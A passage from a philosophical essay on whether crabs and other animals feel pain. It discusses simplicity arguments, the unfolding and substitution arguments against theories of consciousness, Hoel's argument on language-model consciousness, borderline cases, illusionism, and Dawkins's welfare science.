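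But the two hypotheses differ in how complicated they are. Russell's is much more complicated than ordinary history, because it has to include every fossil and memory as a separate fact. Leaving feelings out, as Stemmer's neurological theory did, doesn't make the zombie hypothesis simpler than its rival, because any theory I accept has to include my own pain. The rule "this kind of brain state hurts" covers me and everyone like me. To make everyone else a zombie, I would have to add an exception for every brain but mine.

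One way to make this precise is to write each hypothesis in binary code and halve its prior probability for every extra digit. An exception that took ten more digits would then lower the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. The figure depends on the code, and nobody has shown that shorter descriptions are more likely to be true. But people also rely on simplicity to reject Russell's hypothesis, so it would be odd to distrust it only for other minds.

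Simplicity is less helpful for deciding whether crabs feel pain. Pain might require a cortex, which crabs lack, or only a nervous system that weighs injury against other needs. Both theories are short, neither makes an arbitrary exception, and both imply that every healthy adult human can feel pain. So simplicity is a good reason not to believe that the neighbours are zombies, but we can't use it to work out how far feeling extends beyond humans.

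Love (2026) goes further in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, concluding that science can neither establish nor rule out experience in anything. Love's reason is that scientific findings have to be open to any observer, while an experience is open only to whoever has it. Love suggests replacing "consciousness" in a scientific claim with "the meaning of life" to see whether the claim sounds absurd. The calculation above supports Love only in that no observation can distinguish a feeling crab from a zombie. Evidence can still count against the ordinary ways a crab might lack feeling, which are what people who doubt crab pain usually have in mind.

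Harnad writes in *Exchange with ChatGPT on the "Easy" and "Hard" Problem of Cognitive Science* (2025) that even a perfect correlation between feelings and, say, the release of dopamine would not explain how or why anyone feels. That seems right, but people can use a correlation they cannot explain. A vet who knew that a certain brain signal always went with pain could use it to find out whether a dog was hurting. As with other tests, the correlation is hard to confirm in animals that cannot report pain.

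### Removing the feedback from a network

Doerig and colleagues raised a problem similar to the one about zombies. It uses networks that engineers can build, at least on a small scale, whereas nobody knows how to build a zombie. They target theories in which experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. In the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a number called Φ measures how far a system's parts work as a whole, and a system is conscious if its Φ is above zero. According to Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, experience arises when later stages of processing feed signals back to earlier ones. On both theories, a network in which signals only travel forward experiences nothing.

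Such a network can do the same job as one with feedback. Imagine a single unit that remembers whether a crab has been hurt. At each moment t it receives an input x, which is 1 if something is hurting the crab and 0 if not, and combines it with its own previous state h:

hₜ = 1 if xₜ = 1 or hₜ₋₁ = 1; otherwise hₜ = 0

If the unit starts at 0 and receives 0, 1, 0, its states are 0, 1, 1. It has feedback, because each state affects the next. To remove the feedback, make a separate copy of the unit for each moment:

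```
With feedback            Without feedback

  +-----+
  |     |
  +-> unit --> h         0 --> copy 1 --> copy 2 --> copy 3
       ^                         ^          ^          ^
       |                         |          |          |
       x                         x1         x2         x3
```

Each copy works once and passes its state to the next. The states are still 0, 1, 1, but no signal returns to a unit it came from. This is called unfolding. According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unfolding a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1) × n new ones, so a network with 1,000 memory units running for 100 steps would need 99,000 more. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) points out that some networks, if unfolded, would be too large for any realistic brain or machine.

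The unfolding argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements, which are based on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a network without it that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart unless it looks inside them.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates experience, because they are trying to find out which kinds do.

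Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with an unfolded implant. She would still say that she enjoyed the sound of the rain, and she would give the same answers as before in every hearing experiment. Defenders of a feedback theory would have to either admit that she may still hear the rain, which means giving up the theory, or insist that she doesn't, which no experiment could show. Doerig and colleagues even describe how to build a network that, according to integrated information theory, would be smelling ham while it reported seeing a cat.

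Tononi's side accepts the second premise. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out a version of the theory, compares a network with feedback to an unfolded network without feedback that behaves identically over at least four time steps. *Consciousness* (2014) says that a network without feedback that behaved just like a human would be a "perfect" zombie.

### Replies to the unfolding argument

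Defenders of these theories mostly deny that only inputs and outputs count as evidence. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that researchers should test theories on healthy adults, whose reports researchers can trust because they have experiences themselves. Nobody has that assurance about an unfolded copy. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, had already argued that under integrated information theory, experience has no effect on what anyone says. This would make people's reports about their experience worthless, including the reports the theory is based on.

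This would be a serious problem for the theory, but it doesn't follow from unfolding alone. The same words can have different causes, so pain may still play a part when a person says "it hurts", even if a copy would say it without feeling anything.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, object that the unfolding argument would rule out too many theories. Doerig and colleagues want to keep functionalist theories, which say that experience depends on what a system does rather than how its parts are connected. But most functionalists think the steps from input to output matter. They would say that Blockhead has no mind. Blockhead is a robot, imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, that looks up every response in an enormous table. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish Blockhead from a person either, so the unfolding argument should also rule out theories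 that do distinguish them, leaving only behaviourism. I find this objection convincing.

 

Brains also change as they work. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* notes that unfolded copies match the originals only when both start from the same conditions and run undisturbed, and that the two tend to behave differently once someone interferes with them. *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* proves that if a network's connections change quickly with use, a fixed network without feedback is not equivalent to it. This shows that the second premise is not straightforwardly true of brains, though it does not show that experience needs feedback or learning.

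### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, extend the problem to nearly all current theories. To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, with the experience they infer from a report or other behaviour. Kleiner and Hoel assume that the theory is at least minimally informative, so that for any internal data there are other possible data from which it would predict something incompatible. They also assume that internal data and reports are independent, meaning that the internal data could change while the report stayed the same. The argument then runs as follows:

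1. A person reports seeing a cat, and the theory correctly predicts this from a brain scan.
2. Because the theory is informative, there are other internal data from which it would predict an experience that is not of a cat.
3. Because the data are independent, there could be a system with those internal data that also reports seeing a cat.
4. The same report leads to the same inference, so researchers infer that this system sees a cat. Either the theory or the inference is wrong.

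The same reasoning works for any report. So unless every inference from reports is wrong, the theory is false before anyone does an experiment. A theory can avoid this if its predictions depend entirely on the reports, but then no experiment could count against it. For example, if a theory equates pain with the behaviour from which people infer it, the prediction and the inference can never disagree.

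The fourth step assumes that a report supports the same conclusion whatever produces it, but people don't normally reason this way. "It hurts" is good evidence of pain when a patient says it, but not when a recording plays it. Kleiner and Hoel consider counting only human reports, and object that an octopus's behaviour would then not be evidence. But we could instead treat its behaviour as weaker evidence than a person's. Kleiner and Hoel also suggest that researchers might be able to change the internal data in a human brain without changing the reports, for instance with magnetic pulses. If someone did this and a theory's predictions failed, that would be ordinary evidence against the theory.

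Kleiner and Hoel think that other sciences don't have this problem. They argue that a thermometer measures temperature independently of any measurement of how molecules move, whereas a person's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report. But the physical state of a hot liquid also determines both the thermometer reading and the measurement of its molecules. The contrast seems to assume that experience is not a physical state, an assumption many scientists would reject.

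Ganesh (2020) argues in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that a broad class of functionalist theories is immune because they have no suitable substitutes. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) tries to rule out this exception. He considers replacing a system's program with the shortest one that gives the same outputs, which exists for anything a program can compute. If the theory's prediction changes, it no longer matches the behaviour. If the prediction never changes, Hoel argues, the theory depends on behaviour alone and is untestable.

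Hoel concludes that current language models are not conscious, because a fixed table of responses could replace such a model and no testable theory could imply that the table is conscious. This conclusion also depends on Hoel's stated assumption that some informative and testable theory of consciousness is true. Without that assumption, the argument shows at most that no such theory could imply that these models have experience. Hoel proposes that continual learning exempts humans from the argument, since a fixed table could imitate a learner only if someone supplied the learner's whole history with each new input. Crabs and bees also learn throughout their lives, so the argument does not count against them either.

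These results are about whether experiments can test general theories of consciousness, and none of them proves that animal experience is unknowable. People had good evidence about which things were hot long before they had a good theory of heat, and an owner can likewise have good evidence that a dog is in pain without a theory of consciousness. But the results do weaken any case for or against pain in crabs that relies mainly on such a theory.

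### Questions that may have no answer

The doubts so far rest on the assumption that the crab either feels something or does not, but there may be no fact either way. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head when he died, but there was a definite number. Ancient writers say he was going bald. Whether he was bald is a different sort of question, because even someone who knew the number of hairs might find that the word "bald" neither clearly applied nor clearly failed to apply.

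"Conscious" may have borderline cases too. Nervous systems evolved gradually, and each human brain develops gradually, so it would be surprising if a single extra connection between neurons had turned a creature without experience into one with it. Veit (2026), in *Where Does Sentience Begin?*, thinks the search for a sharp line between conscious and unconscious animals is a mistake. He recounts how Descartes, in a letter of 1646, refused to say that only some animals are sentient, partly because any threshold of complexity would be arbitrary. Descartes also refused to say that all animals are sentient, since that would include oysters and sponges, so he concluded that only humans are. Someone who accepts borderline cases doesn't have to choose a threshold.

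Many people cannot make sense of a borderline case of experience. Albantakis writes that it either feels like something to be a system or it does not. Even a faint experience is an experience. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that our failure to imagine a borderline case is poor evidence against one, because anything we could imagine experiencing would already be a clear case. This answers the objection but leaves us with no idea what a borderline case would be.

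In 1989 Carruthers argued that no animal consciously feels pain, but by 2019 he had changed his mind. In *Human and Animal Minds*, he identifies human experience with information that the brain broadcasts widely to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. Animals have some of these systems and lack others. People understand what experience is from their own case, and Carruthers thinks that understanding does not determine how many of the systems a creature must have to be conscious. He concludes that there is no fact about whether most animals are conscious, and that scientists can fully describe those animals' minds without such a fact.

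David Papineau reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. When people are in pain, their brains are organised in a certain way, and particular kinds of cells make up that organisation. The two always occur together in people, so no human experiment can show which of them pain is. Papineau thinks that our concept of pain doesn't settle this either. If an octopus had the organisation but not the cells, there might be no fact about whether it was in pain.

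Both arguments assume that experience is nothing more than these physical or functional facts. Chalmers would reply that there is a further fact, and that the octopus either feels pain or does not, even if nobody can find out. Birch raised a moral difficulty in 2022. If a view like Papineau's is right, the moral status of many birds, fish, insects and octopuses may also be indeterminate. Birch finds every way of dealing with this troubling, though that does not show that the view is false.

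The difference between an answer that is out of reach and no answer at all matters in practice. If the answer is out of reach, the crab may be suffering, and protecting it is a sensible precaution. If there is no answer, people have to decide how to treat a borderline case, much as legislators set the age of adulthood, without risking a mistake about whether the crab suffers. Nobody can be sure which situation they are in, so someone might reasonably give a 40% chance that a crab feels pain, 40% that it does not, and 20% that there is no fact of the matter. Evidence about its nerves and behaviour could still change all three figures.

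### Illusionism

Illusionists think that people are wrong about what experience is. Dennett, as Love explains, denied that experience has private, indescribable qualities that each person knows directly. He thought there are only brain states that make people react as they do and say that they have such qualities. On this view, neither crabs nor people have a private quality of pain. Experiments can still help determine whether crabs have states enough like the ones that people call pain.

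Love answers that seeing red obviously involves something more than these states, namely the redness. Being persuaded that it isn't there would be "a peculiar kind of defeat". Harnad similarly argues that nobody can doubt a feeling while having it. But illusionists such as Keith Frankish agree that toothache hurts, and deny only that hurting is what it seems to be. Harnad's certainty that feeling occurs doesn't refute this milder claim.

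Even if illusionism is true, it may not make it easier to tell whether crabs feel pain. Many animals may be incapable of pain if it requires a creature to represent its own states as having a special quality, but many more may qualify if an unpleasant state that drives behaviour is enough. Illusionists still have to say which of these matters, and people's reports cannot easily show which, because people normally have both.

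### Welfare without an answer

The biologist Marian Dawkins thinks that animal welfare science should not wait for these disputes to end. In *Why Animals Matter* (2012), she argues that nobody understands how brains produce consciousness, and that scientists who claim to know which animals are conscious make their case for better treatment easier to dismiss. She does not deny that animals are conscious, but she focuses on two other questions, whether an animal is healthy and whether it has what it wants. Farmers, vets and sceptical philosophers can all accept answers to these questions, and she adds that healthier animals are often good for people too.

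The farmed mink, for example, were healthy, but their efforts to reach the pool showed that they lacked something they wanted. People can draw that conclusion, and give mink water to swim in, without knowing whether mink enjoy swimming.

The ethologist Marc Bekoff objected that the evidence for animal feelings was already strong, and that Dawkins's scepticism could harm the animals she wanted to help. Leaving feelings out of the definition of welfare also creates a problem. A robot vacuum cleaner can be in good working order and will return to its charger when its battery is low, but nobody thinks it has welfare to protect. If Dawkins replies that her questions are only about animals, she needs a reason to care about what animals want and not about what the robot seeks. For most people, the reason is that animals may feel.

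Dawkins's questions also would not show when an animal wants something without enjoying it, but they would still improve conditions in most ordinary cases.

On her approach, the declawed crab is clearly worse off, because the injury harms its health and it afterwards loses contests that it might have won. We can know this without settling whether the crab feels pain. But fishers earn money from claws, and lawmakers have to decide whether the crab's interests outweigh that income. It is hard to see how they could decide this without asking how likely the crab is to feel anything.
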